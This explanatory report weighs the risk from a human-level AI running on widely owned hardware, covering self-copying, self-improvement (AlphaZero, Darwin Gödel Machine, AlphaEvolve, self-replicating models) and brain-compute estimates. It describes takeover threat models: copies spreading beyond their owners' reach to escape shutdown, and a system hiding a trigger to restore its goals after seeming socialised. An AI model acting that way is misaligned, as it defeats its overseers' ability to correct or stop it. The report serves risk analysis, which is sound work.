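# Human-level AI on widespread hardware: the danger from software that copies and improves itself

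## The claim, its premises and its terms

The most capable AI systems run in large data centres. A few companies own these buildings, and a government could in principle find, inspect or switch off any of them. People who study the dangers of AI also worry about a program with roughly the mental abilities of an adult human running on hardware that millions of people own, such as a gaming PC or an office server. Put bluntly and informally, the worry is that humanity is "fucked" if a human-level mind can run on widespread hardware.

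Raising and educating a human expert takes decades, but copying a program takes about as long as a file transfer, so one human-level program could become a great many. If the program could also do the work of a good AI researcher, it might improve its own design and become far more capable than the people who built it. In either case, the owner of the original machine could no longer stop the program by unplugging that machine.

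Put this way, the claim is a conditional with most of its content left unsaid. It takes at least five premises to get to the conclusion:

1. A human-level mind can run on widespread hardware, meaning computers that millions of people or firms own.
2. It can copy itself to other machines without help from a person.
3. People cannot remove the copies once they have spread, or cannot do so in time.
4. Enough copies, or an improved version, could overpower humanity.
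5. Its goals would be harmful to people.

Accepting the "if" means accepting only the premise about hardware. The other four premises need separate arguments, and the one about goals is easy to overlook because the blunt wording goes directly from what the software could do to what it would do. If true, the orthogonality thesis, the philosophical claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, implies that harmful goals are possible but not that they are likely.

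### A fast route and a slow route

A single program could lead to disaster by two routes. On the fast route, it improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. On the slow route, it stays at the level of a competent adult but copies itself, and the danger comes from millions of copies working nonstop toward the same aim.

The fast route requires that the software can make itself much more capable, a condition that appears only in passing in the five premises. It does not require widespread hardware, since a system could in principle improve itself inside a single data centre. Widespread hardware matters mainly as a source of extra computing power and as somewhere the system could go if its owner tried to shut it down.

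The slow route doesn't require self-improvement, but it depends much more on the software copying itself and surviving. Copies take time to accumulate, so people would have to fail to remove them for months or years. Another version skips these steps. In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Whoever built the system could start them all, without needing home computers or a program that copies itself.

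| Premise | Fast route: self-improvement | Slow route: many human-level copies |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on widespread hardware | Helps, but not essential | Needed, unless someone with large data centres runs the copies |
| Copies itself without help | Needed only to gain more computing power | Needed, unless people start the copies |
| People cannot remove the copies | For as long as the improvement takes | For months or years |
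| Could overpower humanity | Through superior ability | Through numbers and coordination |
| Has harmful goals | Needed | Needed, and most copies must share them |
| Can make itself much more capable | Needed | Not needed |

Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, the text of a talk, divides the related argument about superintelligence into premises in a similar way. One premise is that an artificial mind would work on the time scale of electronics, in microseconds rather than the hours a brain takes. Another is that the physical limits to computation are high enough to allow decades of further growth in computing power. A fast route relies on both. The slow route could proceed with copies that think at human speed on today's computers. Objections to runaway growth in intelligence therefore don't apply to it, which is one reason to treat it separately.

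### Weights, inference and agents

Suppose a shopkeeper downloads a model that drafts replies to her customers' emails, and runs it on her laptop. Most of the download is one large file of numbers called *weights*. The company that made the model set these numbers by training. It had the model guess the next word in enormous amounts of text, and adjusted the weights slightly after each guess to make the next one better. Engineers also call the weights *parameters*, and usually measure a model's size by how many it has. A model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 16 gigabytes.

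When an email comes in, the laptop multiplies and adds using the model's weights to produce a reply, a fragment of a word at a time. Running a trained model in this way is called *inference*, and it doesn't change the weights.

The shopkeeper can do all this because the company published the model's weights, which makes it an *open-weight model*. A closed model would stay on the company's servers. She would have to send her emails there, and the company could cut off her access at any time, which it cannot do with a file on her own disk. If she copies the file to a second laptop, that laptop has the same model, including everything it learned in training.

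So far the model only writes text for her to read. Now she connects it to her mail program and order records, tells it to deal with the week's complaints, and runs it in a loop. The model picks an action, such as looking up an order. An ordinary program carries out the action and feeds the result back, and the model picks the next one. A model run this way is an *agent*. The claim about widespread hardware is about agents, because a file of weights on a disk does nothing by itself.

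*Self-replication* means that a program makes a working copy of itself on another machine, and that the copy can do the same. If the shopkeeper's agent sent its weights to a computer too small to run them, it would not have replicated itself, because the copy would not work. *Self-improvement* means that a system changes its own code, weights or training, or builds its successor, so that it performs better. An agent that retrained itself on old complaints and became better at handling complaints would have improved itself. The improvement would be *recursive* only if the agent had also become better at the retraining, so that each round made the next more effective.

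### What "human-level" means

In this report, a human-level mind is software that can do nearly any mental task about as well as a competent adult. Researchers more often use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and they disagree on what it means. One reason, *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out, is that many of the definitions come from the companies that sell the models, and each tends to fit what that company's product does best.

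Published definitions of human-level AI differ mainly in what they count. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, traces a definition common in expert surveys to Müller and Bostrom, who asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work but doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many make "most". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and tries to measure them with tests adapted from human psychometrics in ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, with the worst gap in storing long-term memories.

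The definition used here does not include physical skill, so one well-known objection does not apply. In November 2026 Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), that machines still cannot learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old does, and that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old. A program can spread across computers without being able to drive, though LeCun's point may well count against calling the systems superintelligent.

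Even by the narrower standard, people dispute whether the models of late 2026 qualify. One reason is that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes. When Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said in September that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, he named no test or threshold. The other reason is that the models' abilities are uneven. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick credited Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with work that would have taken people months, but the model did not detect unprompted that a literature course it had built was joyless, or that it had explained poems without checking the teacher's own views on them.

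Self-improvement and self-copying depend on different parts of the definition of human-level AI. To improve itself, a system would have to be very good at AI research but could be very bad at much else. A population of copies that had to look after itself would need a wider range of abilities, because it would have to find machines to run on, pay for things, deal with people and recover when a plan failed. A system with uneven abilities might therefore be capable of one long before the other.

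### From Good's paper to the forums

The fast route goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

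Good's paper opens by stating that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, so he did not write this as a warning. According to Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We ...*, discussions of artificial intelligence still rarely leave out his argument.

Good's argument also starts from a more capable machine than the claim about widespread hardware does, one that already outclasses every human designer. A human-level program would be about as good at designing AI as a competent person, and many competent people have worked on AI for decades without setting off an intelligence explosion. The program would need some further advantage, such as speed, numbers or more hardware, to reach Good's starting point.

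Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", and did not have home computers in mind. Three years earlier, Good (1962) had argued that there should sooner or later be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He also thought a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better one to replace it, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He added that several machines in close enough communication might as well count as one, a point that is also relevant to a program with a million copies.

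Later writers turned the argument into a warning. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues restated it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that worked to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The premise about ordinary hardware became prominent in posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the early debate took place and where people call a very fast explosion "foom". *Is it possible to prevent AGI* reports two estimates of what a human-level mind would need. Steven Byrnes's estimate is a single consumer graphics card and 16 gigabytes of memory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's is a home computer from 1995. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* discusses the related idea of a hardware overhang, in which the chips needed to run a new AI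 are already in place all over the world when somebody finds the algorithm.

### An early estimate, condition by condition

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong contributor, began emailing researchers a short list of questions about AI risk. Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Southern California, answered in about 2012. He gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence by 2027. He reasoned partly that hardware able to simulate a human brain would become widely available between 2020 and 2030, and that a human-level mind would probably need less computing power than such a simulation.

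Kruel also asked for the probability that badly done AI would cause human extinction. He used "badly done" to mean a general AI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved to be safe. Demski assumed that the AI would be roughly human-level. He named five conditions and thought extinction quite likely, though not certain, if all of them held.

| Condition | Demski's probability | His grounds |
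|---|---|---|
| The system is autonomous: it has, or forms, long-term goals | 0.1 | Industry would concentrate on non-autonomous systems in the near term |
| It is not socialised | 0.1 | A self-modifying system would tend to adjust its goals when people responded badly to its behaviour |
| It works out how to reach spare computing power on the internet | 0.9 | None stated |
| It has a goal that is very bad for humans | 0.5 | Hard to estimate, and dependent on how capable the system is |
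| It is alone, without similarly capable peers | 0.1 | Once someone has made the basic invention, creating and deploying many systems is easy |

He then multiplied: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00045. Since this covered only one fairly narrow scenario, he rounded it up to 0.001, or one in a thousand, to allow for others. (The version he first posted had a stray extra factor of 0.1 in it, and a reader pointed out the mistake.)

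Three of the five factors are 0.1, and together they multiply to one in a thousand. The factor for computing power hardly reduces the product. Demski was optimistic because he expected AI systems to lack goals of their own, to develop under human influence and to exist alongside others, but each expectation is open to question.

Wei Dai, another forum participant, saw no reason for the chance of a system going unsocialised to be as low as 0.1. The system would have to infer human goals, which people do not fully understand themselves, and it might plant a hidden trigger in its own code to restore its original goals once nobody could punish it. Demski conceded that his figure rested on significant assumptions, including that a young system could not yet hide its feelings effectively. Raising the chance of going unsocialised to 0.9 brings the product to about 0.004. The figure for autonomy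 was a guess about what industry would build. Industry now builds agents, although an agent that pursues a task typed in by its user does not obviously have long-term goals. Setting autonomy to 1 as well brings the product to about 0.04, some ninety times the original.

The condition about peers fits the claim about widespread hardware least well. Demski pictured many versions of the first human-level system working in different places, with different goals and experiences, and cooperating with people more than with each other. A program that had copied itself a million times would have a million peers with the same weights, and they would not check one another in the way he had in mind unless they came to differ. He said that a single agent of merely human capability would be very unlikely to cause extinction, even if that were its explicit goal. He gave no number for the slow route, in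 which many such agents work together.

He brought up hardware again when Kruel asked how likely a human-level AI, running at human speed with a fast internet connection, was to modify itself into something massively superhuman.

| Within | On its original hardware | If it copies itself or otherwise gains processing power |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Very near zero | 1% |
| Days | Very near zero | 5% |
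| Five years | Very near zero | 90% |

Demski thought of intelligence as a combination of processing power and knowledge. The system would keep gaining knowledge but run short of processing power, which it could not increase by modifying itself. If confined to its original machine, it might become superhuman within five years, though not massively so. On this view, the fast route depends on the system reaching other people's computers, and Demski gave that a probability of 0.9. Models of an intelligence explosion differ on whether better software can substitute for hardware, and someone who thinks it can would reject the column of near-zeros.

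Demski was also suspicious of his own method. Multiplying in the probabilities of more conditions can only lower the result, regardless of why those conditions were chosen. Five conditions at 0.5 each give about 3%, and ten give about 0.1%. He wrote that he had started from the belief that AI was terribly risky and had gone looking for factors that might reduce the risk, so he may have found more of them because he was looking for them. Other paths to the same disaster would add to the total, and he allowed for them only in his rounding.

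A more technical problem is that probabilities can be multiplied this way only if the conditions are independent, or if each figure already assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Demski's remarks suggest that his conditions depended on one another. He noted that if the system had peers, the condition about its goals would have to cover the goals of most such systems, and that the danger of a bad goal depended on how much computing power the system could reach. The five premises of the widespread-hardware claim depend on one another in the same way. A reader who gives each of them 0.5 also arrives at 3%, but the chance that people fail to remove the copies should be much higher if a mind fits on an ordinary computer and can move between computers by itself.

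## Programs that copy or improve themselves but stay narrow

Programs could copy or improve themselves long before any software could be mistaken for a mind. Worms, programs that spread from computer to computer without anyone running them by hand, were a nuisance in the 1980s. In 2017 a program that started with random moves overtook one of the best chess programs after four hours of training against itself. Neither threatened humanity, because each was a *narrow system*, competent at one kind of task and unable to apply that competence to others. People who doubt the danger from AI often argue that useful AI can stay narrow too, so it matters what limited these programs.

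### Copying without intelligence

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. If the machine works from a complete description of itself, the new machine needs a description too, so the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. Von Neumann's solution was to use one description twice. The machine first follows the description to build the new machine, then copies the description without interpreting it and puts the copy inside the new machine.

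The same trick works in English:

> Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A line of text can instruct its reader to write out the same line. The words outside its quotation marks serve as instructions, and the words inside them serve as text to copy. Von Neumann worked out a detailed design for a machine that copies itself without needing any intelligence. The machine exists on an imaginary grid of cells, each of which changes according to the state of its neighbours. His colleague Arthur Burks completed the design and published it in 1966.

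Computers make self-copying much easier because they store programs as files that they can both run and copy. Fred Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1984) defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. When someone runs an infected program, the virus can spread to any other program that person is allowed to change. In each of five trials on a shared Unix computer, Cohen's virus gained full control within an hour. Cohen also proved that no virus detector can be right about every program, because someone could always write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector classifies it as harmless.

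Unlike a virus, a worm doesn't need people to run infected programs. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that got into Unix machines in four ways: through a flaw in a mail program, through a flaw in a program for looking up users, through lists of trusted machines, and by guessing passwords. It deleted no files. Morris had tried to stop copies from piling up by having the worm check whether a machine already had one. But he expected administrators to fake the signal that it did, so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and the copies slowed machines to a halt.

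By the usual estimate, the worm reached about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. The court that upheld Morris's conviction put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. The US General Accounting Office reported estimates of the total cost from $100,000 to $10 million, a range so wide that they are little more than guesses.

Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm's code and sent out fixes within days. The worm could break into computers only by the four methods Morris had written, and it could not look for others, as a human intruder would have. Researchers now test whether AI agents can find new methods themselves.

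### How AlphaZero improved

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described how. A neural network takes in the position on the board and produces a probability for each move, *p*, and a forecast of the result, *v*, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its weights start out random, so at first both are worthless. Before each move the program searches ahead, mostly along lines of play that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and then adjusts the weights to reduce

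(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the actual result, *π* is the search's move probabilities, *θ* is the network's weights and *c* is a constant. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third discourages large weights. The search looks ahead, so it usually finds better moves than the network would alone. By imitating the search, the network learns to favour those moves without searching. The next search then uses the improved network and produces better moves for it to imitate.

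AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in under two. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo. Training this quickly depended on running the practice games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, and few people own such hardware.

AlphaZero could not apply the skill it learned in one game to anything else. The network's inputs describe one kind of board and its outputs are moves on that board, so it cannot produce any other kind of action. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. The training also relied on a perfect simulator, which let AlphaZero play any number of games and always determine who had won. Lawyers have no such simulator for court cases.

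AlphaZero's learning method was more general than any network it produced, because it worked on chess, shogi and Go with almost the same settings. But people applied the method to each game, and AlphaZero never changed it. AlphaZero improved its weights but got no better at designing training methods, so its self-improvement was not recursive.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design for a program, called a Gödel machine, that can rewrite all of its own code, including the code that decides on rewrites. Initially, one component works on the machine's task, perhaps badly, while another searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a *utility function*, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

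The searcher looks for a rewrite and a valid proof that making it now would yield more utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite. Leaving the code as it is includes continuing to search, so the proof must also show that the rewrite is better than waiting for another one. From this, Schmidhuber derived a theorem that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and resources. The machine could replace its utility function, but only after proving the new one better by the standard of the old one.

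The proof requirement makes the design safe from bad rewrites, but it also makes it impractical. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. So even with unlimited computing power, the machine would have to ignore improvements whose benefit it could not prove. With limited computing power, it would also miss those whose proofs took too long to find.

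Proofs about modern AI systems are harder still. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool for running tests, which seems obviously useful to a coding agent but may confuse one whose model works better with a different setup. To prove that the tool would help, the machine would need axioms from which it could work out how billions of weights respond to the tool on future tasks, and nobody knows how to write such axioms.

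Engineers rarely prove that a change to a program will help. They make the change and measure what happens. This counts against Schmidhuber's view that the limits of proof should not worry anyone, because people could not do much either where no proof exists.

### Testing instead of proving

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine also replaces proof with measurement. It starts from a single coding agent, a short Python program around a language model, with one tool for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the logs of its attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive.

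The agents made changes that a programmer might have made. Later versions could view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file, and make several attempts at a task, then have a model pick the best. Zhang and colleagues measured the results on the benchmarks SWE-bench, whose tasks require changes to existing Python projects, and Polyglot, which has smaller tasks in several programming languages.

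| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, after evolving on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| The same agents with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| The same agents with OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

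The gains carried over to other models and to the other benchmark, so the agents had learned more than tricks for one test. But all the gains were in programming.

Zhang and colleagues also found some evidence of recursion. They ran a version in which the original agent made every change, however good its descendants had become. That version's gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that agents that were better at programming were also better at improving agents. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the team doesn't know whether a longer run would have kept producing improvements.

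People supplied the benchmarks, the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, the sealed environment in which everything ran, and the language model, whose weights never changed. Not all of these have to come from people. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit their own procedure for making modifications and have improved in several domains. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. The fixed model is a tighter limit, because the code around a model can only make better use of abilities the model already has. Removing that limit would require AI systems to train their successors, which AI laboratories are trying to automate.

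AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, applies a similar cycle to almost any program that a computer can score. The user provides a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that grades the results (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Google's Gemini language models then propose edits. The system runs and grades each edited program, and bases the next proposals on the more promising ones.

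Google DeepMind reports that a program found by its *AlphaEvolve* system (2025) assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres and recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on a method from 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

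AlphaEvolve came closest to self-improvement when it sped up one operation in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Since Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, the system had helped to produce its own successor. But halving the training time would take 69 such cuts in a row, and faster training does not by itself make a model more capable.

The user still has to decide what is worth finding and how to grade it. Novikov and colleagues excluded tasks that need experiments by hand, because a computer cannot grade them. Even in mathematics, writing the grader can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding hidden constraints they had to state before the system would produce valid solutions. People may also have to check the answers. For *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization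 and AlphaEvolve* (2026), researchers had AlphaEvolve improve their optimisation program, then recomputed the resulting record in exact fractions in case it came from rounding errors.

### Language models that reproduce

In all these systems, people chose what counted as better. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, studied language models that reproduce with inherited errors, in some cases with no reward for anything except successful reproduction.

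Most of Hintze's experiments used tiny models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, and followed von Neumann's method of using a description both as instructions and as data to copy. A model emits a *genome*, a program only 1,791 bytes long in its simplest form. Running the genome trains a new model to emit that same genome, so a mistake in emitting it passes to the next generation. Claude Opus 5.5, working as a coding agent, wrote the first genome. Hintze then gave the task to other models. Five of nine flagship models wrote a working genome, as did two open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters. None of the eighteen compressed models that he ran locally succeeded.

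Natural selection worked on these models. Hintze started a population of 100 from a poor copier and had its members compete for a fixed amount of computing power. In 16 generations, the share of exact copies among their offspring rose from 5.5% to 92%. In another experiment, the genome carried instructions for playing a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. When models were selected by their game scores, one lineage played perfectly after 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one graphics chip.

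But selection preserved only what it rewarded. A lineage that gained from using fewer resources to copy itself cut the resources needed per copy more than 20,000-fold. It also lost its attention layer, which a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another, because a model can recite one fixed text without it. Another lineage carried 100 facts that gave it no advantage, and after 300 steps it could answer questions about only 84. When Hintze rewarded speed alone, a mutant that barely trained its offspring took over. The offspring could not reproduce, so the population died out.

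A large model stores far too much information to fit in a short genome. It could copy its weights, but an exact copy has no variation for selection to act on. Hintze added small random changes to the weights of tiny models. Some populations died out and others stopped improving early. In twelve more, the programs disabled the line of code that made the changes, and from then on made exact copies of themselves.

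The remaining option Hintze tested was teaching, in which a new model learns from text its parent writes. He used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters and is small enough for a phone. He trained the offspring on 2 billion tokens, or word fragments, of the parent's output, which took about three days on a top consumer graphics card. On standard benchmarks, the offspring beat chance by only about a third as much as its parent did. Training a population of 100 better-taught offspring would take about four and a half years on one such card.

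Hintze concluded that reproduction by teaching is currently infeasible for a large model, both technically and economically. He measured only one very small model over a single generation, so the conclusion is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one given how fast training costs grow with model size.

The finding offers little reassurance about a human-level program on home computers, because such a program could copy its weights. The copies would not evolve, but they would not need to if the original was already capable enough. Hintze was more worried about tiny models, which need little enough computing power to evolve today. He thought it feasible to breed one that exploits a security weakness instead of catching blocks. He did not test a large model that copies its weights and then trains the copy further.

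### The case for bounded services

Cases like AlphaZero and AlphaEvolve suggest a broader objection to the fear of self-copying and self-improving AI, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A system becomes good at what its designers train or test it for, and at little else.
2. Copying the system, or improving it by the same test, does not extend its reach.
3. People can divide the work they want done into tasks, each with a defined result and a limit on time and resources.
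4. They can therefore get the benefits of advanced AI from many bounded services, without building a system that pursues open-ended goals of its own.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI companies to automate their research task by task, with separate services for jobs such as designing networks, preparing data and testing the results. Together these services could improve AI very fast and reach superhuman skill, but no single service would improve itself, and people would still decide what to build.

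Karnofsky had proposed something simpler in 2012, which he called "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A far more capable tool could similarly work out a plan for curing a disease and show its reasoning, whereas an agent would also carry out the plan.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen accepted that such tools are possible but argued that agents would outcompete them. Somebody has to read a tool's advice and act on it. A competitor who lets the system act directly is faster and saves that person's wages, and in share trading the delay alone could wipe out the profit. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, since a system that can choose its actions can also choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run and how long to think.

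AlphaEvolve supports much of this. It works through thousands of proposed edits without anyone approving them, and Google DeepMind says it did in days what took experts weeks. It would be far less useful as a tool that suggested one edit at a time. But it is also a bounded service in Drexler's sense, because it changes only the code that the user has marked and only to raise the score that the user has defined. Gwern's argument is therefore a stronger objection to Karnofsky's tools than to Drexler's services, though it still applies to the services. If experts need months to specify exactly what they want, a company has a good reason to let the system work that out too, which loosens the limits on the task.

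General models are a bigger problem for the objection. When Drexler wrote, most AI systems did one job, as AlphaZero did. The model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine could criticise an agent, propose a feature and write the code for it, though nobody had trained it specifically to improve agents. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports uses of the company's system in DNA sequencing, power grids, chip design and delivery routes, and describes it as increasingly "a versatile, general-purpose system". Each use had its own measure of success, so each was still a bounded service. But the same family of models could serve them all, and the premise that a system is good at little beyond what its designers tested no longer holds.

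AlphaZero's limits were in its weights, so a million copies of it would still only play board games. A service built from a general model is limited mostly by the software around the model, such as the grader, the permissions and the list of tools. Anyone who copied the weights to another computer could run the model without that software.

Narrow systems can also do great damage. In 2017 the worm NotPetya spread from the update server of a Ukrainian accounting program and wrecked computers around the world. It had no more understanding of its surroundings than the Morris worm. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that a White House assessment had put the damage at more than $10 billion, and the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs. These losses were still very far from a threat to human survival, and NotPetya could not change its methods once its targets had repaired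 their systems.

Two weaker forms of the objection still hold. First, copying and self-improvement don't give a program abilities beyond what its design and training allow, so anyone arguing for existential danger has to show separately that the program is general enough to act on its own in unfamiliar situations. Second, people can get much of what they want from AI through services with firm limits, even when the underlying model is general. But those limits last only as long as whoever runs the model keeps them in place. One company can do that for a closed model, but if a human-level open-weight model ran on widespread hardware, everyone who had downloaded a copy would have to do it.

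## How much hardware a human-level mind would need

Nobody has yet built a mind that everyone accepts as human-level, so nobody can measure how much hardware one needs. Some researchers have tried to estimate it by converting what the human brain does into computer operations. Other evidence comes from language models that already run on home computers, where people can measure how much memory they take, how fast they run and how far they trail the best systems.

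### Training and running

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming graphics card in early 2023, can do about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second, so one card would need about 115 years to train GPT-3. Producing one token with the trained model takes about two operations per parameter, which the card could do in four thousandths of a second if the weights fitted in its memory.

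The premise about widespread hardware concerns running a mind, not training it. Even if a company needed a huge cluster to train the mind, people who had the weights could run it at home if it was small enough.

The gap between the computing power needed to train a mind and to run it may also be much smaller if the mind learns as people do. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes pointed out that a competent 20-year-old engineer has used only about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of engineering work takes. For AI, Karnofsky's estimate of how many copies the training hardware could run implies a ratio of several hundred million. If the ratio were closer to 20, people could both train and run a human-level mind on modest hardware. Byrnes doubted that this would make much difference to efforts to control AI, because he expected the weights of any such model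 to leak eventually.

### Counting the brain's operations

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith asked how many operations per second would be enough for any mental task the brain can do. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. The amount that would be enough could be far more than the minimum. If an old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough for a bridge, but a better design might use fewer.

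He put most weight on a method that counts signals between brain cells. A neuron signals by sending an electrical pulse, or spike, to other neurons across junctions called synapses. A computer that reproduced how every neuron responds to incoming spikes could leave out most of what else happens inside the cell. The calculation has three steps:

1. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. Each neuron spikes between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second.
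3. Calculating the effect of one spike at one synapse takes between 1 and 100 operations.

Multiplying these gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. For 10¹¹ neurons, at 100 to 1,000,000 operations a second each, this requires the same range. Carlsmith thought that learning would probably fit within that range too, and that the brain's other chemical and electrical signals would add little, mostly because they are slower, less precise or rarer.

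Another method starts from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's summary, gives two estimates based on the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, which takes about 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times larger, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵. But the retina does more than this, and neural networks that predict its output more accurately use something like 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, which scales up to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. The two estimates for the retina differ by a factor of at least 10,000, and Carlsmith gave this method less weight.

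Physics sets a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match a human brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If a computer needs no more than one operation for each bit the brain erases, it needs at most about 7 × 10²¹ operations a second. The true figure is probably far lower, because neurons spend much of their energy moving signals around.

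Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is less than 10%. Some evidence supports a higher figure, because researchers have built a deep neural network that reproduces the behaviour of a single neuron in detail, and a brain's worth of such networks might need about 10²¹ operations a second. Other evidence supports a lower figure, since neurons are noisy and redundant and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures stronger, but he noted that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been inclined to favour them.

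Carlsmith also left out memory and how fast a computer can move data between memory and processor. Either can be the real limit. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he could not store the strengths of all its synapses, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith warned readers not to infer from his figures which computers could match a brain.

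### The case for one gaming PC

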